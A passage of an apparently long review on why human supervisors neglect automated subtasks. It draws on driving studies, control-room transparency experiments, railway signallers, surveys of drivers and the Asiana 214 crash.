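Letting go of the wheel doesn't necessarily make drivers look away, either. In research for the German car industry association VDA, drivers using hands-off systems that monitored their gaze watched the road at least as much as drivers using hands-on systems. This matches the Volvo result that reminders can control where people look. Neither finding shows that drivers who watch the road expect to have to act.

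### Accurate and inaccurate expectations in Virginia

The Volvo researchers improved the instructions from one experiment to the next but never deliberately gave drivers different accounts of the same car. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) did this with 96 drivers in Virginia in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. In training, they told half the drivers that they would probably need to help the car's steering system, and the other half that they might need to in rare circumstances. Within each half, some drivers got a car that steered well, and others got one that wandered between the lane markings and couldn't take curves unaided. The training was therefore accurate for half the drivers and inaccurate for the rest.

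The drivers drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched videos. Midway through the track session, either a safety driver with hidden controls steered the car over the right-hand lane marking, or the car in front swerved away, revealing another that had slowed from 40 to 20 miles an hour.

Drivers whose training led them to expect good steering had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on public roads and just before the surprise, whether or not the steering was actually good. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.0 (no effect) to more than 9. Training had no significant effect on how quickly drivers dealt with the surprise. Thirteen drivers hadn't reacted after six seconds, when the staff stepped in.

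This is weaker evidence against training than it appears. The two versions differed only in what they said about steering, but half of the drivers met a slow car, a speed-control problem about which all the drivers had received the same information. By the time they met the hazard, the drivers had also driven the car long enough to form their own opinion of it.

Several of the drivers who met the slow car watched it without braking and told the researchers that they wanted to "see what the car would do". The Volvo drivers who waited for their car to act behaved in much the same way, but waiting was reasonable for the drivers who met the slow car, because their adaptive cruise control could slow the car behind a moving vehicle. Justified and unjustified reliance look the same to an observer until the automation reaches its limit, which is a good reason to ask people what they expect as well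 as record what they do.

After the surprise, the drivers kept their hands on the wheel more often and spent less time looking at the videos, even though the researchers had told them that no further surprise was planned. Their trust ratings didn't fall significantly, though, so Volvo's ratings may not be a precise measure of what its drivers were prepared to leave to the car.

### Later simulator studies

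Exact repeats of the Volvo trials are hard to find, but a simulator study at the University of Leeds includes the comparison with manual driving that those trials lacked. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated town, twice manually and twice with automation that let them take their hands off the wheel. Each drive included six potential hazards, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, and half of these became real. The researchers told everyone that the automation could neither detect nor respond to hazards.

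Drivers first looked at the hazards equally early with and without automation, except that with automation they sooner noticed a pedestrian who stopped at the kerb. Lee and colleagues suspect this difference was due to chance. But drivers acted later with automation. When a pedestrian stepped out from the left, manual drivers typically braked or steered about 0.6 seconds before the danger became real, and supervising drivers about 0.4 seconds after. Supervising drivers also responded about a second later than manual drivers when an oncoming car turned across their path, and 0.6 seconds later when a pedestrian came from the right.

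The Volvo trials found the same gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it, and here each driver served as their own comparison. Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the system to respond despite the instructions, or that they needed extra time to take hold of the controls. But participants were also told to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, and touching the brake switched it off. A manual driver can ease off for a pedestrian who might step out with little downside, whereas a supervising driver who did so would have gone against the request. Drivers may have waited until the danger was real because they were trying to follow the instructions, not because they trusted the car.

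Automation may also delay recognition of hazards. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand. They also overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond. Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* says this overestimation suggests that drivers come to misunderstand what the system does. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Leeds results, because the Leeds researchers measured when drivers first looked at a hazard, which can happen well before they recognise it as one. If drivers overrate their readiness, asking them whether they are prepared to take over will not identify those who would wait too long.

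## Experiments that made the automation visible

The Volvo drivers had to guess whether their car would steer around the bag. If supervisors leave a subtask alone because they can't see what the automation is doing, showing them what it is trying to do and how should lead them to check the subtask more, or at least to catch more of the automation's failures. Researchers have tried this many times, often with some benefit. But most of them measured how well people understood the automation or whether they accepted its advice, and a display could improve either without getting an operator to check a subtask she believes the automation handles.

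### Three experiments in a replica control room

Skraaning and Jamieson ran the most realistic tests, three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. In the first two, they made visible the automation that acts on single components, such as controllers, protections and interlocks (which block an action until some condition holds). According to a review of such experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), they added signs of automatic activity next to the components on the screens, dedicated displays that let operators follow a controller or program in detail, and verbal messages that reported what the automation was doing. In the second experiment, some messages also explained why a piece of equipment had failed.

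With these additions, crews responded faster to minor and major upsets and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They were also better at detecting process deviations and verifying information, and they rated the work as less complex. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, when messages gave the reason for a failure. The review reports the direction of each effect but not its size, because the studies' statistics varied too much for a quantitative comparison.

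Verifying information is close to checking an automated subtask, so this result supports the argument that opacity contributes to the failure to supervise. But the additions were introduced together, so the benefit could come from better knowledge, better-directed attention or both. A symbol beside a valve might correct a false belief about the controller, whereas a verbal message might, like an alarm, reach an operator who was looking elsewhere.

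In the third experiment, an automated procedure system took the plant through a cold start-up while crews monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. This appears to be the 2009 start-up study in which screening found 17 probable cases of crews losing track. Some crews had to work out the automation's progress from the plant's readings. Others also had two screens showing which part of the sequence was running, any alerts, and past and upcoming actions. The extra screens didn't improve situation awareness, workload, goal achievement or self-rated performance, and crews who had them detected fewer deviations and verified less.

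Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the automation simultaneously, and that the separate screens drew their attention. Skraaning and colleagues cite the 2009 experiment as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Overload doesn't fit the ratings very well, since overloaded operators would presumably have reported a higher workload. Distraction fits better, because an operator who takes sixty readings an hour, twenty of them from the new screens, has forty left for the plant but may not feel busier.

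Crews without the screens may also have had an advantage, because they had to watch the plant to find out what the automation was doing. Another possibility is that seeing an automated procedure complete its steps on a screen reassures people that the automation is handling everything, which would strengthen the belief that transparency is supposed to correct. The experiment's measures can't distinguish this effect from distraction.

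The third experiment differed from the other two in the kind of automation, the crew's role and where much of the information appeared. Any of these differences could explain its result, so we can't conclude from it that transparency doesn't work for procedure automation. A useful follow-up would show the procedure system's progress next to the valves and pumps it operates, instead of on separate screens.

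### Displays built around the plant's purposes

Ecological interface design instead uses graphics to show a plant's purposes and physical constraints, based on Rasmussen and Vicente's work domain analysis. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) compared such displays with mimic displays in a simulator of a working 1,200-megawatt reactor. Skraaning was also an author, so much of the nuclear evidence on better displays comes from the same few people.

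Six licensed crews took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the turbine operators. Each crew used three sets of displays:

- computerised versions of the plant's original wall panels
- improved mimics, with small trend graphs and some graphics that combine readings
- ecological displays

The plant's procedures covered the faults in only half of the scenarios. In every scenario, the first alarm came after five to ten minutes, and the operators then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the fault. Experts had listed in advance what a good operator would do, and an observer awarded up to three points for each item.

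The ecological displays had a marked advantage only for faults outside the procedures, and only before the first alarm. In the tank example, that is the period that matters most, when the leak is growing and no alarm has sounded. The interaction of display, fault and phase accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores, after an adjustment for workload. Lau and colleagues had expected the displays to help with unfamiliar faults after the alarm as well, because in theory they support problem-solving, but found no such benefit.

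The crucial comparison also rests on only six scores per set of displays, because each crew met just one unfamiliar fault with each set. The scores measured how well operators did their work, and didn't separately record whether they had checked an automated subtask. The team also measured situation awareness, but Burns and colleagues reported those results separately.

The ecological displays also weren't designed to expose the automation, because work domain analysis leaves out controllers. The trial therefore suggests that seeing the process more clearly can help people notice trouble early, even if they learn nothing more about the automation.

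### The SAT model and its weak support

Researchers who want to show the automation itself have most often followed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. An agent here is a program that pursues goals with some independence. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, set out its three levels, which a tank display might apply as follows:

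- **Level 1, goals and proposed actions:** hold the level at 50 percent by opening the inlet valve further.
- **Level 2, reasoning:** the level keeps dropping below the setpoint at the present inflow.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes and uncertainty:** the inflow will probably reach its limit in two hours, if the trend continues.

The levels are usually cumulative, so a Level 3 display contains all three. An operator with all this information would know that the controller was about to run out of capacity. She still wouldn't know whether dealing with that was her job, because none of the levels covers who must act. Skraaning and Jamieson's definition of transparency does include the automation's responsibilities.

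In their 2020 report for the Idaho National Laboratory, Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the attempts to validate SAT. They thought it premature to accept the model, partly because designers put different information at the same level and sometimes spread one level's information across several. Even displays from the laboratory that developed the model were inconsistent. If one team's Level 2 contains another's Level 3, a difference between their results is weak evidence about the levels.

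The model predicted that performance would improve from level to level, but it only sometimes did. Effects on trust were occasionally convincing, but in one study they appeared only in particular blocks of trials. Effects on situation awareness were weak or absent. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a control condition without any of the added information, because comparing one level with another can't measure the effect of the whole approach.

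These are good reasons to doubt the model, but its components may still be useful. Projected outcomes could help tank operators, and the early warning on screen B in the earlier example relies on much the same information. Skraaning and colleagues also make the broader criticism that nearly all the research comes from military command and control, which seems a justified concern for control rooms.

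### Seventeen studies, five of them about supervising

Van de Merwe and colleagues' review covers more than SAT. They searched for experiments published from 2000 to the start of 2021 on transparency in safety-critical work, and 17 of the 1,575 papers they screened met their criteria. Nine of these were military and one, Skraaning and Jamieson's, was nuclear. Twelve used participants who weren't experts in the work, typically students or local residents.

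The results generally favoured transparency. Situation awareness improved or stayed the same, and only two studies found a higher workload. In one of them, much of the increase came from ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra text people had to read.

The participants' tasks matter more than the overall trend for understanding why operators fail to supervise subtasks. In six studies, participants responded to proposals, such as by accepting or rejecting a plan for a drone. These studies showed the clearest benefits, because participants with more information often got better at telling good proposals from bad ones. But someone who must press a button before anything happens can hardly forget that she has a part in the decision, although she can approve a plan without checking it. In another six studies, participants only watched and never had to intervene,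 so there was no intervention for them to miss.

In the other five studies, people supervised automation and stepped in when necessary. Transparency generally helped there too, but the procedure experiment was among the exceptions. In the remaining studies, participants steered a robot back onto its track, worked alongside a soldier's robot or kept drones away from hazards. None of these tasks much resembles supervising a controller that has worked perfectly for two years.

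One of the studies of proposals did record checking. Airline pilots, acting as ground operators, reviewed an automated planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other airports, and they verified the plans less when the planner was more transparent. This may have been sensible if the display gave them information they would otherwise have had to look up. They may also have found the displayed reasoning convincing and looked no further. Verification also fell in the procedure experiment, so it isn't safe to assume that greater transparency will lead people to check more.

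Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later tested 34 nautical navigators (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). The navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, half of them complex. Four versions of the display revealed different amounts about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. Greater transparency improved situation awareness without adding to workload. Complex traffic reduced comprehension, but greater transparency cancelled that effect. Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning.

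A few more seconds of reading could matter on a ship about to collide, but not for a tank that takes thirteen hours to empty. The experiment tested understanding in navigators whose task was to study the display, so it can't show whether an officer on watch at three in the morning would open the display.

### Explanations that people may not read

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency protects people from advice they have learned to rely on. A program called the Recommender proposed one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, and 193 participants, mostly students, accepted its choice or picked the other vehicle. They also judged whether the program's information was accurate. The program was 65 percent reliable for some participants and 90 percent reliable for others. Everyone could see how it scored the vehicles, and half could also see which hazards it had taken into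 account and how much each changed the score.

The fuller explanation made decisions faster and more accurate. With the less reliable program, it stopped people from rejecting too much good advice. But it didn't make people less likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable program. Gegoff and colleagues think people monitored and verified the more reliable program less, so they would have missed errors that the explanation exposed.

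This result is consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against the chance of finding an error. When nine recommendations in ten are sound, studying the reasons is seldom worth the effort, however clear they are. A better display makes it more likely that a check will catch an error, but it doesn't necessarily make the error seem more likely. Transparency may therefore help least with the automation that people are most tempted to leave unchecked. However, the experiment measured whether people accepted the advice, not how closely they examined the explanation, so their neglect is inferred from the pattern of errors.

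Adding information can also fail to help even when people use it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students did a similar task with a program that was right 75 percent of the time. About half also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. Showing how the program reached its advice improved decisions, but showing its confidence had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

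When the confidence label read "somewhat", participants took longer and rejected more bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice. The paper cites an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter in which many pilots disagreed with any advice that came with low confidence. A person who does this is using the label instead of checking. The students' task was to accept or reject advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning of low confidence would prompt an operator to look at a valve.

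In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much to see, which could avoid clutter. Transparency again made people's use of automation more accurate, but choosing the level gave no more accuracy than a fixed setting.

### Where Army aviators looked

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, came closer to measuring how much people neglect an automated subtask, because they tracked where people looked. Their 24 US Army aviators did four jobs at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a marker on a target and managing fuel. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over any of the jobs. The automation was designed to be fallible and scored about 80 percent on most of them.

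Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, a panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the software switched automation on and off. In the other two, the aviators saw only when the automation switched on or off. The researchers also varied how control passed between the aviator and the software. Sometimes the software suggested a change and the aviator decided, and sometimes the software took over or returned a task automatically.

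The panel had no significant effect on how long aviators looked at jobs the automation was doing. That isn't very surprising, since the panel showed why the software had taken over a job, such as managing the fuel, and not how well the software was doing it. Whether the software or the aviators made the changes in control made more difference. On average, aviators looked at the automated fuel job about 26 percent of the time when the software imposed the changes and 13 percent when they made the changes themselves.

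Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as more trust, and count it in favour of letting aviators decide when to hand over a job. With automation that makes regular mistakes, less looking could equally be complacency. But when the software imposed the changes, extra checks were of little use to the aviators because they couldn't take a job back. They may have kept looking at the fuel because it could become their job again at any moment, whereas someone who has handed over a job herself doesn't need to check who is responsible for it.

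Vogl and colleagues' main conclusion about transparency, that it increases workload, needs more caution. Aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed between the two kinds of display. The conclusion depends heavily on measures of multitasking and responses to the warning lights. The report's text describes both as worse with the panel, but its table of averages shows both as better. The text also says that aviators without the panel were better at forecasting what would happen next, while the table gives them lower scores. The text and the table can't both be right, so this study isn't a sound basis for hiding information from pilots.

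### Feeling what the controller does

All of these displays compete for the supervisor's visual attention. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) propose using touch instead. A person who steers by hand feels every correction, but a supervisor usually sees only the result. If a joystick moved under her hand as the automation gave its commands, she could feel what those commands were meant to do.

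There is a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Suppose a controller corrects in proportion to the remaining error, so that

command = *K* × (target − output)

where *K* is a fixed number. Rearranging gives

target = output + command / *K*

If *K* is 3, the output is 48 and the command is 6, the target must be 50. A supervisor who sees only the output has to assume it is close to the target, which is a poor guess whenever the controller lags. In Gilbert and colleagues' simulation, which included a human-like delay, using the command reduced the typical error in estimating the target by about 30 percent.

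They then tested ten people. An experimenter, playing the part of the automation, used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets, and the participant had to say which one. In some sessions participants had only the screen. In others they could also watch a second joystick that copied the experimenter's movements, or rest a hand on it. They named the right target 87 percent of the time with the screen alone, 85 percent when they could see the joystick and 88 percent when they could feel it. Only the difference between seeing and feeling was statistically significant, so the test didn't establish that feeling the joystick is better than having only the screen. The experimenter also tracked the targets less accurately in the sessions with a moving joystick, which may have hidden some of its benefit.

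Several participants said that when they could only see the joystick, they ignored it or found it distracting. This resembles the aircraft cases, in which the control wheels turned while the crews looked elsewhere. A pilot with a hand on the wheel might have noticed sooner. Feeling the automation's actions through a control suits driving and flying better than control rooms, where an operator may have thirty controllers and cannot hold them all. The experiment also measured how well people understood the automation's goal while they were trying to identify it, so it does not show whether they would keep a hand on the joystick once they considered the job someone else's.

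### Whose job the participants thought it was

None of these experiments measured the responsibility belief itself. The table shows what they measured instead.

| Study | Checking an automated subtask | Understanding | Acceptance of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson, three experiments | Partly, through verification of information | Yes | No |
| Lau and colleagues | No | Yes, as situation awareness | No |
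| van de Merwe and colleagues, navigators | No | Yes | No |
| Gegoff and colleagues | No | Partly, by judging the program's information | Yes |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | No | No | Yes |
| Vogl and colleagues | Yes, through gaze | Yes | No |
| Gilbert and colleagues | No | Yes, of the automation's goal | No |

Vogl and colleagues came closest to measuring the belief. They froze the simulation and asked their aviators which jobs the software had recently been doing. This was one of a set of questions on comprehension, on which scores averaged about 0.64 out of 1 when the software imposed changes of control and 0.84 when the aviators decided on them. People evidently keep better track of who is doing what when they decide on the handover themselves. But the question doesn't measure the belief directly, because an aviator can know that the software is managing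 the fuel and still believe, correctly or not, that she must notice if it runs low.

An experimenter could measure what operators believe the automation handles by asking each one, before a slow leak begins, who is supposed to notice if the tank's controller reaches its limit. Some operators would then get a display of the controller's remaining capacity, and others would get the same display with the added line "Operator must open reserve supply at limit." If operators acted only when they saw the added line, showing them the automation's goals and means would not have been enough to make them act.

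## Field observation and surveys of people who supervise automation

Railway signallers in parts of Britain have worked for decades with a machine that sets routes for trains. Supervising it is their job, and nobody stages failures for them on an ordinary shift. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers at work and then asked their opinions of the machine.

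Automated Route Setting (ARS) follows the timetable, sets a route for each train and determines which goes first when trains run late. The signaller has to make sure it sets the correct routes at the right time and in the right order. He can switch it off, block it on one stretch of track, or set a route before it does. ARS doesn't show which route it is about to set, so he has to predict this from experience.

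### Ninety minutes in the signal box

Balfe and colleagues made 24 observations at eight workstations, each from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m. Every five seconds an observer recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or having "quiet time", which covered anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
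|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4–66% |

Signallers at the same workstation differed widely in how much they monitored and intervened, although they handled nearly the same trains. Balfe and colleagues conclude that the individual determines these levels. That may be too strong, because one man they observed twice at the same workstation intervened far more on one day than the other, with no disruption to explain it.

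The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS, and Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who did the most of each activity with those who did the least. Signallers who rarely intervened agreed more strongly than frequent interveners that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. The two groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence.

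This is the basis for the paper's claim that understanding matters more than reliability in real workplaces. But the signallers were all rating the same dependable system and agreed that it performs well in normal running, so their answers on that point can't explain why some of them intervene more than others. Laboratory experiments find large effects of reliability partly because the experimenters vary it.

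The groups were also small, with five to eight men in each. Comparing 19 statements across three activities makes 57 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance. Nine were, all in the direction Balfe and colleagues had predicted, so some of the differences are probably real, but I wouldn't put much weight on the result for any single statement.

### When understanding goes with less watching

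Signallers who found it easy to understand what ARS does had more quiet time, as did those who assumed ARS was right when they were unsure of a decision. Time spent monitoring didn't differ significantly with any of the survey answers, but signallers with a lot of quiet time generally monitored less, so understanding seems to go with somewhat less monitoring. This seems to conflict with the argument from opacity, which suggests that people who understand a machine better should supervise it better.

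The lighter watching may have been justified. Quiet spells at the desk lasted 20 seconds on average, and nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes. Signallers often stepped in after a period of sitting back, so they were evidently still following what was happening. Most considered ARS less competent than themselves, and they strongly disagreed that it copes well with disruption. In 21 of the 24 observations there were no problems or only minor ones, so the signallers were mostly relaxing when they had reason to trust ARS.

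Balfe and colleagues recorded what signallers did, but not what they missed. To settle the matter, a study would have to count the poor routing decisions that ARS made and record who caught them.

The signallers' answers also measured how well they thought they understood ARS, which may differ from how well they did. Those who rarely intervened agreed more that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although according to the paper it doesn't indicate which route it will set. Some of the understanding they reported may therefore have been confidence. Asking them to predict what ARS would do with a particular late train would have been a better test.

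Here, opacity may instead lead signallers to intervene more. A signaller who can't tell which route ARS will choose may set the route himself to be safe. Understanding ARS better would then spare him unnecessary work, but it wouldn't make him check a subtask he had been neglecting.

### Who controls the speed after the driver steers?

Researchers can use surveys to find out whose job people think a task is, which an observer in a signal box can't see. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) questioned 838 people, mostly from the United States and Britain, about a car that was steering and controlling its own speed when the driver intervened. They asked who would then "primarily perform" the control of speed, of distance to the car in front, and of steering. The table gives the percentage who answered "the driver" for partial automation,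 which the driver has to supervise throughout.

| What the driver does | Speed | Distance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87% | 85% | 77% |
| Turns the steering wheel | 46% | 47% | 94% |
| Presses the accelerator | 86% | 73% | 44% |

Kim and colleagues compared the answers with the owner's manuals of nine brands. Pressing the brake switches off automatic speed and distance control in all nine, and most respondents answered correctly. Turning the steering wheel leaves these functions on in all nine, but only a little over half of respondents knew this. Several other questions have no single correct answer because the brands differ. For example, turning the wheel switches off automatic steering in five brands but not in the other four.

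A driver who turns the wheel and wrongly thinks she now controls the speed will pay attention to something the car is already doing. But if she taps the brake behind a lorry and wrongly thinks the car is still keeping its distance, neither she nor the car may be doing so. About one respondent in seven made the second mistake. It is a mode error, and telling the driver that the cruise control is off should be enough to correct it.

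Few respondents chose "I don't know", even though Kim and colleagues hadn't told them how the car worked and most hadn't used both automatic steering and adaptive cruise control. They were answering questions about an imaginary car, without driving one. Who performs the steering is also a different question from who must notice if it goes wrong. More than 99 percent said they would keep their hands on the wheel after every kind of action, including many who thought the car would be steering, so people can evidently assign a task to the car and still expect to be involved in it.

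### Tesla drivers on trust and taking back control

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, interviewed 103 people who used driving automation almost daily. All had Tesla's Autopilot, and most also had FSD Beta, which extended automated driving from highways to other roads. Of those interviewed, 79 percent said that Autopilot doesn't make driving autonomous, and 90 percent said that it is a hands-on feature. But 93 percent trusted it, and 75 percent agreed that it had no safety issues.

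Most of these drivers knew the rule, and most saw little danger in the system. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that a correct understanding of the automation did not prevent complacency and misuse. Drivers described taking their eyes off the road, hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals because they trusted the car.

By contrast, only 42 percent trusted FSD Beta, and Tesla had warned its users by email that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time. Drivers described taking over when it swerved towards other cars, ran stop signs or braked for no reason. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) analysed what the same 103 people said about why they or the car ended automated driving. Turns, objects in the road and failures that the driver anticipated were among the most frequent themes. Drivers also took over because a passenger was uncomfortable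 or the car's behaviour embarrassed them. Sometimes the car handed back control because the driver had stopped paying attention.

Many drivers stepped in before FSD Beta failed, and some admitted that it might have handled the situation. After half an hour of smooth driving, the Volvo drivers had tended to wait. Experience of frequent mistakes probably explains much of the difference, since the drivers' formal responsibility was the same with both Tesla systems.

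Software produced Nordhoff's frequencies by counting where certain words occurred close together in the transcripts, so they do not show how many drivers or takeovers there were. The sample was also unusual, because Nordhoff and Hagenzieker recruited mainly through online forums, and 91 percent of participants were men and 30 percent were engineers. These participants may know the rules better than the average owner, and they may also enjoy testing the system's limits more.

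### What cameras and car logs recorded

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how people's behaviour changes when they have a partially automated car for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that 29 volunteers who borrowed a Volvo ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving unassisted. One group, recruited because they drove a lot on highways, spent over 30 percent of their automated driving time distracted. This doesn't prove that the automation caused all of the distraction, because a driver who wants to answer a message may switch the automation on first.

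In the second study, 14 people who were new to partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. The car reminded them to pay attention if it didn't detect their hands turning the wheel slightly. They drove just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to respond before the warnings escalated, and they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders.

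Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road in the Volvo trials, where a staff member watched each driver's face. The Tesla's sensor, however, could detect only force on the steering wheel, so drivers learned to apply that force. About half of the warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, which probably encouraged them to see the warnings as a nuisance rather than a sign that they had stopped supervising.

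By contrast, according to the AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior*, drivers in an experiment had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, which may mean that they paid more attention to their surroundings. But the extra workload could also come from the effort of watching the automation. People may also supervise more conscientiously in an experiment than in everyday driving.

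In the largest recent set of road data on takeovers, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They analysed 6,206 of these, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged. This does not necessarily show vigilance, because braking is a common way to switch the automation off.

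Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time to collision, calculated from the cars' current speeds, was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Brakes take time to work, so this doesn't show that the drivers had acted too late. Wang and Zhou collected only clips in which the automation disengaged, which is a bigger limitation for studying neglect because it excludes drivers who ignored a hazard while the automation stayed on.

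Car logs and cameras don't show why a driver looked away. In a simulator experiment, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers looked at the speedometer less often during automation than during manual driving. This could be because people stop checking a subtask they have handed over, but it would also be sensible to check less after setting the speed once if the car reliably kept to it.

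### Knowing the rule and acting otherwise

It is hard to find surveys that ask owners whose job it is to notice trouble while the automation is running. AAA Foundation (2026) asked drivers about trust, perceived safety, concerns and which kinds of automation they would adopt. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey of about 600 regular users that comes closest. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving* reports that 53 percent of the Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their system as self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. These differences may reflect who buys each car as well as how each system works.

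Drivers can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving while knowing that it isn't. One driver in Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's study agreed that Autopilot is a hands-on feature, but explained that on the highway its mistakes are slow enough to catch with hands off the wheel. This driver held the wheel there only "to appease the system". The driver understood the rule but judged that following it wasn't worth the trouble. That judgment may be wrong, but it was based on a belief about how the automation fails, and the driver still expected to be the one to catch its mistakes.

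Some design features seem to affect what drivers do without changing what they believe. Certain systems stay on when the driver makes small steering adjustments, and IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that most drivers think their own car works this way, whether or not it does. Drivers whose cars do work this way were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel than drivers whose cars don't. Most drivers in both groups held the same belief about their car, so that belief can't easily explain the difference, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

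People who correctly say that they are responsible sometimes still behave as if the machine were, and some of the Volvo drivers crashed after explicit instruction. But the interviews suggest that many of these people think the danger is low, or do what they can get away with. One driver told Nordhoff and Hagenzieker about writing an entire email at the wheel of a Tesla Model X, whose camera didn't monitor drivers. The same driver avoided doing this in a Model 3 because its camera did monitor them. The driver was equally responsible in both cars and knew that complacency was a risk.

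## Accident investigations

The drivers and signallers in these studies mostly faced no serious consequences for what they left unchecked. Accident investigators start from a case where supervision failed, and they often have recorded speeds, lever positions and, if the crew survived, interviews. One airliner crashed in 2009 and another in 2013 after the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen airspeed, stopped doing so during the approach and the pilots noticed too late.

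### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777. An experienced 777 captain, on his first flight as an instructor, was monitoring him, and a third pilot was observing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* and later accounts by its investigators give this sequence:

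1. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster.
2. That mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the pilots have selected. Less than a minute earlier he had entered 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
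4. Because he had moved the levers, the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves them where the pilot puts them and does not control airspeed.

The word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot, and the instruments showed the airspeed throughout, but none of the three pilots noticed the change of mode. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Roger Cox, who worked on the investigation, writes that all three said they believed the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and kept the selected speed. The 777 has a feature that activates the autothrottle when the speed stays too low for a second, but it doesn't work in HOLD.

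Many other 777 pilots the investigators interviewed didn't know about this exception. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, and the airline's training slides left it out. One instructor, who had run into it several times himself, warned his students, including the pilot flying. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, the pilot was still "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far.

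The thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds. During the first 42 seconds, the speed fell from 169 knots to the 137 the crew had selected. It kept falling at about a knot a second for the next 28 seconds, to 109, before the instructor pushed the levers forward. Idle thrust and a falling speed were therefore normal at first, then became dangerous without looking any different. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers had meant it to prevent stalls in cruise. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concluded that such alerts may be ineffective on an approach.

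Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports a presentation by Cox and his fellow investigator William Bramble. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. According to Bramble, the crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, and this influenced where they looked. They were also tired and busy. Around that time the instructor was going through the landing checklist, and the pilot flying was trying to slow the descent.

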